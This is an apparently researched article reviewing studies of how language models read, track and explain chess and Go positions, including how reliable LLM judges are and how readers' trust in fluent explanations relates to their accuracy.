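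A reader with a board can spot a misplaced bishop at a glance, but has to play through the first three moves of a variation to find an error on the fourth. The error classes describe symptoms, and one cause can produce several of them. A model that overlooks a pawn may claim a nonexistent threat that runs through it, then recommend a move that the pawn blocks.

The Qwen models also had trouble with FEN itself. Hebbar and colleagues first let them reason before answering, within every model's limit of 2,048 tokens (word fragments). Qwen3-8B reached the limit before writing any commentary on 46 of 50 positions, and Qwen3-32B did so on 31. In the printed example, Qwen3-32B tried to decode the rank `r2q1rk1`, left out the final 1, counted seven squares instead of eight, and kept starting again until the limit cut it off, before it reached the move it was supposed to explain. Hebbar and colleagues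 therefore switched reasoning off for both models in the main experiment, so the error rates may not apply to the same models with reasoning on and a higher token limit.

### How reliable are the verdicts?

Hebbar and colleagues tested the judge against four chess players with Lichess blitz ratings between 1800 and 2200, which is strong club level. The players saw 50 atomic claims with the board and engine analysis but without the judge's verdicts. The researchers deliberately chose more claims that the judge had rejected (35) than accepted (15).

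The individual players agreed with the judge 83–94% of the time when it had called a claim incorrect, but only 14–57% of the time when it had called a claim correct. The errors ACT-Eval reports are therefore usually real, but a claim that passes may well be false.

Overall, each player agreed with the judge on 69–83% of the claims, while pairs of players agreed with each other on 73–91%. Hebbar and colleagues conclude that the judge is about as consistent as another human would be. But overall agreement overstates the judge's reliability, because most of the sampled claims were false. If a player agreed with fewer than half of the judge's acceptances, a checker that rejected all 50 claims would have matched that player better than ACT-Eval did.

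The clearest evidence comes from 29 claims that all four players marked incorrect with high confidence. ACT-Eval accepted six of them (21%), and the same judge without tools accepted 48%. ACT-Eval accepted only 15 claims in the whole sample, so 40% of its acceptances were errors that every player recognized.

If the judge wrongly accepted claims at this rate in all its verdicts, GPT-5.4's factual precision without tools would drop from 54% to about 35–40%, even after restoring the few claims that the judge had wrongly rejected. But 15 claims are far too few to correct the figure reliably. The share of accepted claims that are actually wrong could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 65%, and the sample mixed commentary from different models. Some of the disagreement may also be about imprecise wording, because Hebbar and colleagues counted a claim as incorrect when a player rated it "mostly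 correct".

The judge's coverage scores were more reliable. On 25 positions, two of the players rated the gold atoms complete in 92% and 88% of cases, and their own coverage scores correlated with the judge's at 0.73 and 0.75. The judge gave lower scores than they did, with a mean recall of 0.33 against their 0.41–0.47.

### The knight that White could not stop

The judge, GPT-5.4, also rejects true claims. One commentary included the claim that after Black plays Nc6, White cannot prevent Nb4. GPT-5.4 used its tools to try several White replies and found that Nb4 was still legal after them. This supports the claim, but GPT-5.4 treated it as a refutation and marked the claim incorrect.

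Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging the same claim, considered a3, the move most likely to stop the knight because it guards b4 with a pawn. The engine showed that a3 would seriously damage White's position, so Gemini concluded that White had no satisfactory way to prevent Nb4 and accepted the claim.

GPT-5.4's method was weak even apart from the reversed conclusion. The tool it used can fill in an opponent's move with random legal replies, but samples at most three. If White had 30 legal moves and only one of them stopped the knight, three different samples would include that move only a tenth of the time. Claims that use words such as "cannot", "must" and "forced" cover every reply, so a small random sample is a poor way to test them.

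Hebbar and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge mattered by having both models judge the same commentary on 225 pairs. The sub-claim error rates below are low because they come from commentary that the models wrote with tools.

| Commentary by | Judged by GPT-5.4 | Judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.5% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.5% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.3% | 15.3% |

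The ranking stayed the same, but the gap between Gemini and GPT-5.4 grew from 2 percentage points to almost 10. Each judge also gave its own commentary a lower error rate than the other judge did. Hebbar and colleagues found cases where Gemini caught real errors that GPT-5.4 had accepted, and others where GPT-5.4 had wrongly rejected Gemini's claims, so Gemini may be the better judge. Or models may tend to overlook the same mistakes when judging that they make when writing. Distinguishing these explanations would require human verdicts on the disputed claims.

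In places, Hebbar and colleagues call their error rates conservative or lower bounds. When they discuss limitations, they are more careful and treat the rates as estimates that depend on the judge, which both misses errors and raises false alarms. The human study suggests that the missed errors outweigh the false alarms. Large differences, such as the one between Gemini at 10.8% and Qwen3-8B at 55.5%, are much safer to rely on than the exact percentages.

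### Good Go moves with weaker explanations

No comparable audit checks each claim in Go commentary with a rules library and an engine. The closest evidence comes from human graders. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes LoGos, a language model trained to play Go and explain its choices in ordinary language. On a test of 1,000 positions, the larger version picked one of KataGo's candidate moves 88.6% of the time, slightly more often than a program that imitates top amateurs and professionals.

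Amateur Go players then graded LoGos's answers. They marked each move as correct or incorrect and each explanation as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, choosing "ambiguous" when they found it hard to decide. The counts were:

| Explanation | Correct move | Incorrect move |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 121 | 4 |
| Ambiguous | 60 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 37 | 3 |

The graders accepted 218 of the 226 moves, or 96.5%. Ma and colleagues report that 55.6% of the explanations were correct, which is close to the share among the accepted moves (121 of 218). Across all 226 answers, the graders called 18% of the explanations incorrect and 27% ambiguous.

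Some of the incorrect explanations contain plain errors about the board. LoGos called D17 a "star point", one of the nine marked points on the grid, but the star point in that corner is D16. In another game it described F17 as a "knight's move" from a stone on D17. A knight's move goes two lines in one direction and one in the other, but F17 is on the same row as D17 with one point between them, which players call a one-space jump. LoGos chose a good move in both cases. A short program could have detected both errors from the coordinates alone.

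The ambiguous explanations are a different problem. When LoGos recommended O4, it wrote that the move would neutralize Black's offensive and establish a solid base in the lower right, which could be said of many moves. Ma and colleagues consider this explanation far from wrong, but an experienced player would have said that O4 cuts Black's stones apart and punishes Black for overreaching.

Parfenova's *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) measured this kind of vagueness by deleting the moves from explanations of 200 endgame puzzles and asking another model to guess which move each explanation described. In a controlled comparison on 50 puzzles, adding the explanation to the position improved the model's accuracy by less than three percentage points. The explanations came from GPT-4.1-mini, an older model.

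Ma and colleagues gave each explanation a single grade, so the results don't distinguish an explanation with one wrong term from one that misread the whole board. The main text describes the graders as several top amateurs, while the appendix mentions more than twenty amateur enthusiasts, and the paper gives no figures for how often they agreed. The results still show that a strong move doesn't guarantee a sound explanation, since the graders called the explanation incorrect for about one in six accepted moves.

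### Comparing models with human commentators

*GameCommBench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent benchmark, collected human commentary on chess, Go, football, basketball and the video game *League of Legends*. The chess part has 2,159 commented turns from the site GameKnot, and the Go part has 2,857 from the Chinese server Foxwq. For chess, each model received the FEN before and after the move. For Go, it received an ASCII board and the move in both coordinate systems, which should prevent the confusion over row numbers that can make a model read a Go position upside down.

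The scoring method first sorts each piece of commentary into description (what is happening), analysis (why, and what comes next) and background (players, history and so on). To score description, GPT-5.4 lists events from the human commentary and the position, GPT-5.4-mini extracts events from the model's commentary, and GLM-4.7 looks for matches between the two lists. Correctness is the share of events in the model's commentary that have a match on GPT-5.4's list.

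Analysis becomes a graph. The individual statements are its nodes, and links such as "because" or "if" are its edges. Analytical faithfulness is the share of nodes and edges that the judge considers supported:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{N_{\text{true}} + E_{\text{true}}}{N + E}$$

N is the number of statements and E is the number of links between them. A link counts as true only if both statements it connects count as true. An audit can use the graph to penalize a commentator who states two facts correctly but wrongly claims that one causes the other.

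Across all five games, the six models averaged 0.227 for descriptive correctness and 0.246 for analytical faithfulness. GPT-5.4 did best on both, with 0.281 and 0.439. Human commentary scored 0.78 for faithfulness. If these scores were the share of statements that are correct, the models would be getting about three quarters of their statements wrong, far more than ACT-Eval found for the same GPT-5.4.

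These figures aren't error rates, however. Zheng and colleagues describe the analysis check as grounded in the state of the game, but their printed instructions tell the judge to use the list of reference events as its main evidence and to mark a statement false if it depends on facts missing from that list. The judge has no engine or rules library. Suppose White plays Nf3 and a model correctly points out that the knight attacks e5. If the human commentator mentioned only that White was developing a piece, the judge may count the statement about e5 as unsupported. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this problem for descriptions of board games, where human commentators don't mention every true fact about a move.

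The comparison with humans has the same weakness. The reference events come largely from the human commentary, so that commentary has an advantage when the judge looks for support. Some of the gap between 0.78 and 0.246 surely reflects better analysis by people, but the benchmark can't measure how much.

Zheng and colleagues checked their method in several ways. Human annotators agreed with more than 90% of the judgements in most steps, but with only 81% of the verdicts on logical links. Replacing the judge with Gemini 3 Flash produced a similar ranking of models for faithfulness, with a correlation of 0.77. These checks support using the method to compare models, but not necessarily to measure how often they misread a board.

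The most informative result for chess and Go comes from a side experiment on a quarter of the board-game turns. The main tests had kept the models' reasoning to a minimum. When Zheng and colleagues allowed the maximum, analytical faithfulness changed as follows:

| Model | Minimal reasoning | Maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.206 | 0.532 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.250 | 0.364 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.235 | 0.246 |

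Gemini's score more than doubled with reasoning switched on, while Claude's barely changed. The reference lists were the same in both conditions, so gaps in the lists can't easily explain an improvement this large. At least for some models, an audit run with reasoning off may be a poor guide to performance with it on.

### Newer models

The audits so far cover models that already have successors. The newest general model in these evaluations is GPT-5.6-Sol, which *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* compares with QUEEN, a small model built for chess. That study used Stockfish to test the sequence of moves each model predicted and a language model to grade the writing, but it did not check each claim in the prose.

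GPT-5.6-Sol's predicted lines were free of mistakes in 65.1% of tactical puzzles and 61.5% of ordinary positions, slightly below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 66.9% and 63.0%. A mistake is any move that lowers the expected win rate by at least 10 percentage points. The figures therefore measure how well a model plays out a line, which can contain a blunder without any false statement about the board.

The grade closest to an audit is conceptual coherence, scored from 1 to 5, which covers the correct use of chess ideas and the absence of hallucinations. GPT-5.6-Sol received 3.61, Gemini 3.30 and QUEEN 2.76. GPT-5.6-Sol was also the judge, so its first place needs confirmation from another judge. Like LoGos in Go, QUEEN found good moves more reliably than it explained them. Its low grade is harder to dismiss because it had the highest share of mistake-free lines, 68.8% on puzzles and 66.6% on ordinary positions.

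## Why the errors are hard to see in the text

People found most of the errors described so far by comparing the commentary with the position. A reader who has only the text can reject a comment that contradicts itself or breaks the rules, since no position could make it true. But if a comment would be true of some legal position, the reader can't tell from the text alone whether it is true of the actual one.

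The sentence "White's knight on f3 attacks the undefended pawn on e5" is true of many positions and false of many others, such as those where e5 is empty, and it reads the same in every case. Careful reading can sometimes show that a comment is not true of any legal position. Otherwise, a reader has to see the position to know whether the comment is true.

Errors are even harder to detect from the text alone in Go. A Go position is legal as long as every group of stones has an empty point beside it, so almost any list of stones describes a possible board. o4-mini's description of the four-stone position named only three stones, and it would have been correct for a board with just those three. Ananthula and Kumarappan conclude that explanations like these can't be distinguished from plausible hallucinations without a signal from KataGo or a similar engine, though a correct list of the stones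 would be enough to check claims about which stones are present.

### Fluency and the odds of truth

Readers often treat confident, well-organized prose as a sign that the writer knows the subject. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, shows when this is justified:

$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{fluent}) = \frac{P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{true})\,P(\text{true})}{P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{true})\,P(\text{true}) + P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{false})\,P(\text{false})}$$

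About 54% of GPT-5.4's atomic claims passed the ACT-Eval check when it wrote without tools. Suppose that 95% of its true claims and 95% of its false ones are fluently written. After reading a fluent claim, the probability that it is true is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.54}{0.95 \times 0.54 + 0.95 \times 0.46} = 0.54,$$

exactly what it was before. The 95% cancels out, and so would any other figure that is the same for true and false claims.

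A visible contradiction is much better evidence, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that a claim is true. Suppose one false claim in twenty contradicts itself and no true claim does. Finding a contradiction then proves the claim false, but finding none raises the probability that it is true only from 54% to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.95 × 0.46), or about 55%.

When comments come from different writers, the more fluent ones can be less accurate. In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024) asked five chess players, who could see the board, to rate comments by people and by models. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's comments averaged 0.84 for fluency and 0.36 for correctness, while human comments from GameKnot averaged 0.62 for both. A reader who preferred the more fluent comment would usually have picked the less accurate writer. GPT-4o is an old model,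 so the size of the gap may have changed.

Technical vocabulary isn't a much better guide to accuracy. Parfenova checked whether explanations of endgame puzzles mentioned the ideas one would expect, such as a pawn racing to promote. In pawn endings, GPT-4.1-mini chose the correct move 14.0% of the time when its explanation mentioned an expected idea and 11.1% of the time when it didn't. In rook endings, it did worse with the expected vocabulary (9.2%) than without it (14.3%). These figures measure whether the move was right, not whether each sentence was true, but they give a learner little reason to trust a comment just because it uses the expected chess terms.

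### Mistakes that show without a board

Two of the three errors in the Gemini bug reports could be spotted from the text alone, because a pawn can never stand on h1 and a bishop on d5 is always light-squared. To spot the error in "exchange of queens", a reader needed the position to know which piece stood on f1.

Readers can detect other mistakes from the geometry of the board alone, such as the claim that a knight on f3 attacks c5, which is false in any position. In Go, o4-mini's comment about the corner fight was contradictory because it put E17 in both a black group and a white chain. Readers still have to notice such clues, and a model may miss them. Google's AI Mode defended its claim about the dark-squared bishop even after it had output the correct rule for finding a square's colour.

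Illegal sequences of moves are harder to recognize because chess notation usually leaves out the starting square. If a comment recommends Nd5 followed by Nf5 for White, the knight on d5 can't make the second move, but White may have another knight that can. A comment is easier to reject if Black captures White's last knight and White then moves a knight. Readers can reconstruct the whole position if the text includes every move from the start of the game, but commentary on a single move rarely includes them.

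To confirm most of the error types that Hebbar and colleagues list, a reader must compare the text with a position, and one type requires two positions. If a commentator credits a move with opening a file that was already open, a reader can tell only by looking at the board as it stood before the move. None of the audits reports what share of errors a careful reader could find from the text alone.

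A second answer can also help reveal an error, as it did when two models gave conflicting scores for the same Go game. Agreement would have proved much less, because two models can misread a board in the same way. Readers seem to use inconsistencies as clues. In an experiment with general-knowledge questions, Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves.

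### Advice that fits every position

Some commentary can't be shown to be wrong because it makes no definite claim. o4-mini ended its comment on the four-stone position with "shape is about timing" and its comment on the corner fight with advice to watch liberties (the empty points next to a group). Both remarks would suit almost any game, so they can't be wrong about the position on the board, and the reader learns nothing about it from them.

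Fact-checking methods have little choice but to skip remarks too vague to verify. ACT-Eval leaves out general chess wisdom and phrases such as "creates pressure" and "improves the position". A comment with nine platitudes and one correct statement about a rook would therefore have a factual precision of 100%. Atomic recall helps expose this problem, but most of ACT-Eval's pairs have no gold atoms to compare with.

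Vague commentary can avoid errors by claiming little. GAC, a small neural network from 2018 trained on GameKnot comments, wrote an average of 8.9 words per comment. One was "Black moves his queen to a safe square." In the study by Kim, Goh and colleagues, players rated five kinds of commentary and gave GAC the highest score for correctness, 0.63, and the lowest for completeness, 0.15. GPT-4o wrote three times as many words and scored 0.40 for completeness, but it had many more opportunities to be wrong.

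In another version of Parfenova's guessing test, two models saw the explanations with the moves deleted, but not the position. Neither model's first guess was ever right. This result is weaker than it sounds because the models returned a readable move only 12–20% of the time, and Parfenova counted the rest as failures.

### A judge that scores everything except correctness

Researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's text, because expert readers are slow and expensive. Kim, Goh and colleagues built one for chess called GCC-Eval. It grades each comment from 1 to 5 on four qualities, with a separate prompt for each:

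| Quality | What the judge receives |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Position, move, comment and engine evaluation |
| Completeness | Position, move, comment and engine evaluation |
| Clarity | Position, move and comment |
| Fluency | Comment only |

None of the four is correctness. The judge doesn't simply pick a grade, either. GCC-Eval takes the probability p(s) that the model assigns to each grade s and computes a weighted average:

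$$\text{score} = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s \times p(s)$$

The engine evaluation is meant to make up for the judge's lack of chess knowledge, but it contains very little about the board. In the example Kim, Goh and colleagues print, Black checks White's king with a bishop on d2:

```
8/3nk3/1p4pp/1N1P1p2/1bP2KP1/3P1P2/7P/8 b - - 0 0
```

The hint consists of an evaluation of 232 centipawns, the expected reply (the king goes to g3) and a note that the best and second-best moves are about equally good. This helps the judge decide whether praise for the move is justified. If the comment had also claimed that the bishop attacks a rook on e1, the hint would be the same. To catch the error, the judge would have to work out from the final `8` in the piece placement that White's back rank is empty. GCC-Eval has the necessary information but depends on the judge's ability to read FEN, and models that misread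 FEN when they write commentary may also misread it when they grade.

Hebbar and colleagues say that GCC-Eval also shows the judge a human reference comment. The prompts that Kim, Goh and colleagues printed don't include one, so the two teams may have used different versions. A reference could help the judge notice ideas that the model's commentary missed, but it would rarely contradict a rook that the model invented, because human commentators don't list the pieces that are absent.

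In one example from Hebbar and colleagues, GCC-Eval gave a fluent comment 4.9 out of 5, although two of the comment's three main claims were false. The comment also covered none of the ideas the expert annotator considered important. Because the score is the weighted average described above, 4.9 means the judge assigned at least about 90% of its probability to the top grade.

To find out how often this happens, Hebbar and colleagues scored 500 comments from five models with both methods. ACT-Eval found that at least half of the checkable sub-claims were false in 264 of them. GCC-Eval still gave many of these comments a score of 4 or more:

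| GCC-Eval score of 4 or more | Share of the 264 comments | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 39.8% (105 comments) | 34.1–45.8% |
| Completeness | 25.0% (66 comments) | 20.1–30.5% |

The 264 comments are fairly reliable examples of bad commentary, because human players usually agreed with ACT-Eval when it called a claim false. But Hebbar and colleagues give no figures for the other 236, which matter just as much. If 80% of those had received a high relevance score, a high score would double the odds that a comment was mostly accurate, but if only 40% had, it would leave the odds unchanged.

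A comment can also be relevant but false, so a high relevance score for a false comment isn't strictly a mistake. The score becomes misleading when someone treats it as a measure of overall quality. Kim, Goh and colleagues suggest using GCC-Eval in place of human evaluators as a training objective, which would reward a model for relevant, complete and fluent text without directly penalizing it for mentioning a rook that isn't on the board.

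In the same study, the players rated the relevance of GPT-4o's comments at 0.49, slightly below the 0.52 they gave to human comments. But GCC-Eval gave GPT-4o's comments 0.79 and the human comments 0.51. Across individual comments, its scores correlated with the players' at between 0.40 and 0.56, depending on the quality being rated. Those correlations are higher than for older measures based on shared words, but low enough that GCC-Eval could miss many well-written errors.

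### The same judge with and without tools

Claims known to be false test a model's ability to spot errors more directly. Hebbar and colleagues' study includes 29 such claims, which all four of its players confidently rejected. GPT-5.4 wrongly accepted 48% of them without tools and 21% with tools.

Hebbar and colleagues conclude that tools account for most of the judge's ability to detect errors. By a simple count, GPT-5.4 caught 15 errors without tools and 23 with them, so the tools helped a great deal, but the judge also caught many errors without them. The test included only false claims, so a judge that called everything false would have scored perfectly, and the results can't show how many true claims GPT-5.4 would have rejected without tools.

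The 21% also flatters the judge with tools, because the human study consisted mostly of claims that this same judge had rejected. Of the 35 rejected claims, 23 were confirmed errors, compared with six of the 15 accepted ones. GPT-5.4's commentary without tools has a more even mix, with about 54% of claims accepted and 46% rejected. If the same proportions held there, the share of confirmed errors that the judge missed would be

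$$\frac{0.54 \times 6/15}{0.54 \times 6/15 + 0.46 \times 23/35} \approx 42\%.$$

This figure is rough, and the miss rate without tools would probably change too, because the new mix would contain more errors that are hard to catch.

Parfenova's experiments suggest that even commentary on a different position can mislead a model. She had Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, rank every legal move in 50 endgame puzzles. Given only the position, it ranked the correct move in its top three in 42% of cases. When she added a brief explanation taken from another puzzle, this fell to 26%. With longer explanations that calculated variations, it fell from 40% to 22%, and with teaching-style explanations from 36% to 30%, a change small enough to be chance. The prompt always included the position, so Qwen could in principle have detected the mismatch. Parfenova didn't test unrelated filler text, which might have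 had some of the same effect.

### Readers with a board and readers without one

People who can see the board judge comments much better than they could from fluency alone. In the study by Kim, Goh and colleagues, five players with an average Chess.com rating of 1776 each scored 250 comments, at about one a minute. They agreed far more on correctness than on the other four qualities. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.54 for correctness and between 0.18 and 0.24 for the others. This shows that the players saw similar errors, though nobody checked their scores with a rules library.

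Even with a board and an engine, people can disagree about whether a claim is correct. Some pairs of players who checked claims for Hebbar and colleagues had both and still disagreed on about a quarter of the claims.

A direct test of whether readers notice the errors would give the same readers true and false commentary, with and without the board. The available studies of readers don't make this comparison. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes an experiment in which learners solved chess puzzles about forks and pins with no explanations, empty ones or useful ones. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and the experiment compares useful text with filler, so it doesn't test whether learners notice false claims. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) reports that even beginners at the negotiation game *Diplomacy* did not blindly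 follow an AI's advice, but it also cites conflicting results from other fields.

The closest evidence on readers who can't check an answer comes from exam questions. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems together with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Each participant judged eight answers and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

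| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Explanation in favour of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

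No group did much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Palod and colleagues call the usual explanations persuasive but not informative, which is a little stronger than their results support. Explanations in favour of the answer raised acceptance of right answers by almost 14 percentage points and of wrong ones by only about four, and the full reasoning didn't increase acceptance of wrong answers at all. Each acceptance figure is based on about 100 judgments, so even a gap of a dozen points could be due to chance.

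The ability to check the answer made a larger difference. Among participants who saw only the answer, 80.0% of judgments were correct on problems they said they could solve immediately, compared with 46.7% on problems they said they couldn't solve. Participants labeled the problems themselves, and the groups were small. When participants rated the full reasoning as helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, but only 55.8% of their judgments were correct.

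Arguments on both sides produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, but asking a model to criticize its own chess commentary may not help. A model that misreads where a bishop is could base both the praise and the criticism on the same wrong position.

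## Experiments on reading and tracking the board

A model can put a bishop on the wrong square because it misread the position in its prompt, or because it read the position correctly but lost track of it a few moves into a variation. The finished comment rarely shows which happened. Researchers therefore ask models for the position itself, or for facts that follow from it, and change one feature of the input to see whether the answers improve.

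### One move in two formats

Kim and colleagues gave models a position and a move and asked for the resulting position, once with FEN and once with ASCII boards. Before any chess training, Qwen3-8B scored 47.4% with ASCII boards and 3.9% with FEN.

One of their printed examples helps explain the difference. A white knight on f3 captures a black knight on e5, which changes two ranks:

| Rank | FEN before | FEN after | ASCII before | ASCII after |
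|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | `3Pn3` | `3PN3` | `. . . P n . . .` | `. . . P N . . .` |
| 3 | `2N2N2` | `2N5` | `. . N . . N . .` | `. . N . . . . .` |

On rank 5, a lowercase n becomes an uppercase N in both formats. On rank 3 of the ASCII board, the model only has to replace the knight with a dot. In FEN, the square the knight left merges with the two empty squares on each side of it, so the model has to add 2 + 1 + 2 and write 5. If it writes 4, the rank has only seven squares.

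The score for each answer is the number of correct ranks divided by eight. This is generous because a normal move changes at most two ranks, so a model that ignored the move and copied the old position would score at least 6/8, or 75%. Qwen3-8B scored much lower in both formats, so failing to apply the move can't be the main reason for its low scores.

A likelier reason is that many answers weren't usable boards. Kim and colleagues found that the models answered in the requested form less often in FEN. If an unusable answer scores zero and every usable one does at least as well as copying, then at most about 5% of Qwen3-8B's FEN answers were usable (3.9/75), compared with up to 63% of its ASCII answers. The twelvefold gap therefore reflects trouble with writing FEN as well as reading it, whereas a commentator only has to read it.

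The gap narrows as models get larger, but it remains substantial across the sizes and model families in the test.

Training on the task removes the problem of unusable answers. After it, Qwen3-8B used the right form practically every time, so the remaining differences come from what it wrote. The table gives the share of positions it got completely right, with short and long versions of the written reasoning:

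| Route from question to answer | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| FEN to FEN | 53.9% | 61.3% |
| ASCII to ASCII | 93.4% | 71.3% |
| FEN to ASCII to FEN | 82.4% | 91.2% |

The bottom row is the best evidence that the encoding itself matters. The question and answer are in FEN, as in the top row, but the model draws the new position as a grid before it writes the answer. With short reasoning, both methods took about the same number of tokens (276 with the grid and 267 without), so the gain of 28.5 percentage points doesn't come from writing more. The gain also shows that the trained model can read a position from FEN. Updating the position seems to be harder when the model stays in FEN throughout.

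Most of the trained model's wrong answers were nearly right. With FEN and long reasoning, it got 93.0% of ranks correct, or about one and a half wrong ranks per wrong board. The figure for ASCII boards with short reasoning is the same. A comment based on such a board would get most of the pieces right, like Claude Sonnet 4's list, which misplaced one bishop by one square.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the model could assemble the grid method from its parts. They trained Qwen3-8B separately to turn FEN into a grid, apply moves on a grid and turn a grid back into FEN. When asked to do all three in a row, it got fewer than one position in 200 completely right. Only about 64% of its ranks were correct, again fewer than it would have got by copying. The untrained model often draws a grid unprompted when looking for the best move in a FEN position, but a model that can draw a grid won't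 necessarily do so when it would help.

The format made little difference to how well the model chose moves. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only to find the engine's best move, it succeeded in 18.1% of positions with either format. A benchmark that scores only moves could therefore miss a weakness that matters a great deal for commentary.

### How Qwen3-32B misread a rank

The failed attempt at `r2q1rk1` in the study by Hebbar and colleagues shows the trouble with FEN step by step. The string describes the eighth rank, Black's back rank, which has a rook on a8, two empty squares, the queen on d8, an empty square, a rook on f8, the king on g8 and nothing on h8.

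Qwen3-32B tried to identify what stood on c8, where Black was about to move a rook. It first called the FEN string "the first rank" and considered whether c8 held a rook, then noted that FEN has an orientation. Going through the squares, it put a knight on g8 and the king on h8. The string contains no knight, and h8 is empty. Qwen3-32B had apparently used the letter k twice, once for "knight" and once for "king".

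It then rejected this result and counted again, one character at a time:

$$\underbrace{1}_{r}+\underbrace{2}_{2}+\underbrace{1}_{q}+\underbrace{1}_{1}+\underbrace{1}_{r}+\underbrace{1}_{k}=7$$

The phantom knight was gone, but so was the final 1, leaving a total of seven instead of eight. Qwen3-32B recognized that the total was wrong but couldn't find the missing square.

The 2,048-token limit cut Qwen3-32B off on 31 of 50 positions (62%), which shows only that the model didn't finish in time, not that it can't read those positions. With more tokens, it might have found the missing square or repeated itself indefinitely. Hebbar and colleagues print one of the 31 failures and call it representative, but some of the others may have used up their tokens analysing moves.

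The limit was also low for a reasoning model. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025), a benchmark of 3,500 chess questions, allowed such models up to 32,000 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5 used 9,142 on average, more than four times the limit that stopped Qwen3-32B. Many of GPT-5's successful answers would have counted as failures under the shorter limit. The printed example is therefore good evidence of how a model can misread a FEN line, but the count of 31 is weak evidence of how often that happens.

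### Long move lists in Go

If the prompt gives the moves instead of the board, a model has to reconstruct the position as well as read it. LoGos, the Go model built by Ma and colleagues, originally received a list such as "1.X-Q16 2.O-D16", with X for Black and O for White, and had to choose the next move. To reconstruct the board after 141 moves, it had to place 141 stones in order and remove the captured ones. A stone captured at move 80 still appears in the list, and a later move may place another stone on the same point.

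LoGos chose good moves less often as the list of moves grew. KataGo, which works from the current board, did not decline. Ma and colleagues then added the current position to the prompt as a 19×19 array, with 1 for a black stone, −1 for a white stone and 0 for an empty point, and repeated the whole training procedure. The new version remained accurate after more than 200 moves.

The array removed the need to work out the position from the moves, and most of the decline disappeared. That would not have happened if late positions were just harder to play. Prompt length can't be the main problem either, because the new prompts added the array to the moves and were therefore longer.

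However, Ma and colleagues retrained LoGos on the new prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding an array to the prompt would help a model without that training. They also measured only whether LoGos picked one of KataGo's candidate moves. A model can find a good move while misdescribing the stones around it, as LoGos did when it called D17 a star point. The array probably helped LoGos represent the board more accurately, but nobody compared its descriptions before and after the array was added.

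### What ChessQA separates

ChessQA comes closer to testing reading and tracking directly. Its "structural" category has 11 types of question with 100 questions each, all based on FEN. Some ask the model to list every piece on the board, the legal moves or the squares a piece controls, or to name the piece giving check. Three types test tracking by giving the model a position and a sequence of 1–5, 6–10 or 11–15 moves. The model has to write the resulting FEN, and a single wrong character makes the answer wrong.

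GPT-5 with reasoning got 97% of the structural questions right. It scored only 40% on judging who stood better, where it had to pick the engine's evaluation from five options and guessing would give 20%. Its score over the whole benchmark was 79.3%.

The 97% covers reading, rules and tracking together, but it still limits how many tracking errors GPT-5 could have made. Three percent of 1,100 questions is 33 wrong answers. If all 33 were on tracking questions, GPT-5 would still have gotten 267 of those 300 right, or 89%. Part of the 3% may come from the answer key, which treats a piece pinned to its king as controlling no squares, although a pinned rook can often still move along the line of the pin.

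GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the strongest model in the test, which also included Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both now have successors. More than a year ago, then, a leading model could read FEN and update it through a dozen moves, at least when asked to and given room to reason. Tracking was a little easier in the test than in commentary, because the questions gave each move's starting and final squares, as in g1f3. A commentator who writes Nf3 has to know which knight can get there.

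Without reasoning, GPT-5's score on the whole benchmark fell from 79.3% to 44.0%. Reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.7 percentage points across the six models that Wen and colleagues tested with and without it.

To measure how much misreading costs, Wen and colleagues added a complete list of the pieces and their squares to the prompts for two weaker models:

| What the prompt contained | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
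|---|---|---|
| FEN only | 24.1% | 14.5% |
| FEN with different format examples | 23.4% | 14.5% |
| FEN with a list of pieces | 31.0% | 23.5% |

New format examples barely changed the scores, so the gains come from the list of pieces rather than from changing the prompt in general. One type of question asks for that same list, but those 100 questions can account for at most about three points. The rest of the gain, at least four points for Gemini and six for Claude, suggests that misreading the board had caused some of the errors on other questions. Both models still failed more than two thirds of the time when given the list, so most of their errors had other causes.

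GPT-5 also occasionally misread boards. Wen and colleagues examined its wrong answers and found misplaced knights and invented pieces. In other cases it analysed the position soundly but gave the wrong move, which a reader who saw only the final answer could easily mistake for a misreading.

### Giving the model the legal moves

A list of legal moves leaves a model less to work out than a list of pieces does. It shows where the player's pieces can go, which lines are blocked and how the rules apply. If a model's illegal moves come from misreading the board or misapplying the rules, the list should prevent them.

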